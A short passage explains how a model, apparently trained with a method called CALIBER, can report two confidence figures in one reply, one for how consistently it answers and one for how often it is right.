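The conflict exists only because one number has to represent both consistency and accuracy. CALIBER shows that a model can learn to state two confidence figures with different targets in one reply. A developer could train one figure on consistency and the other on accuracy. The model could then report that it would give the same answer 95% of the time but is right on only 80% of similar questions.
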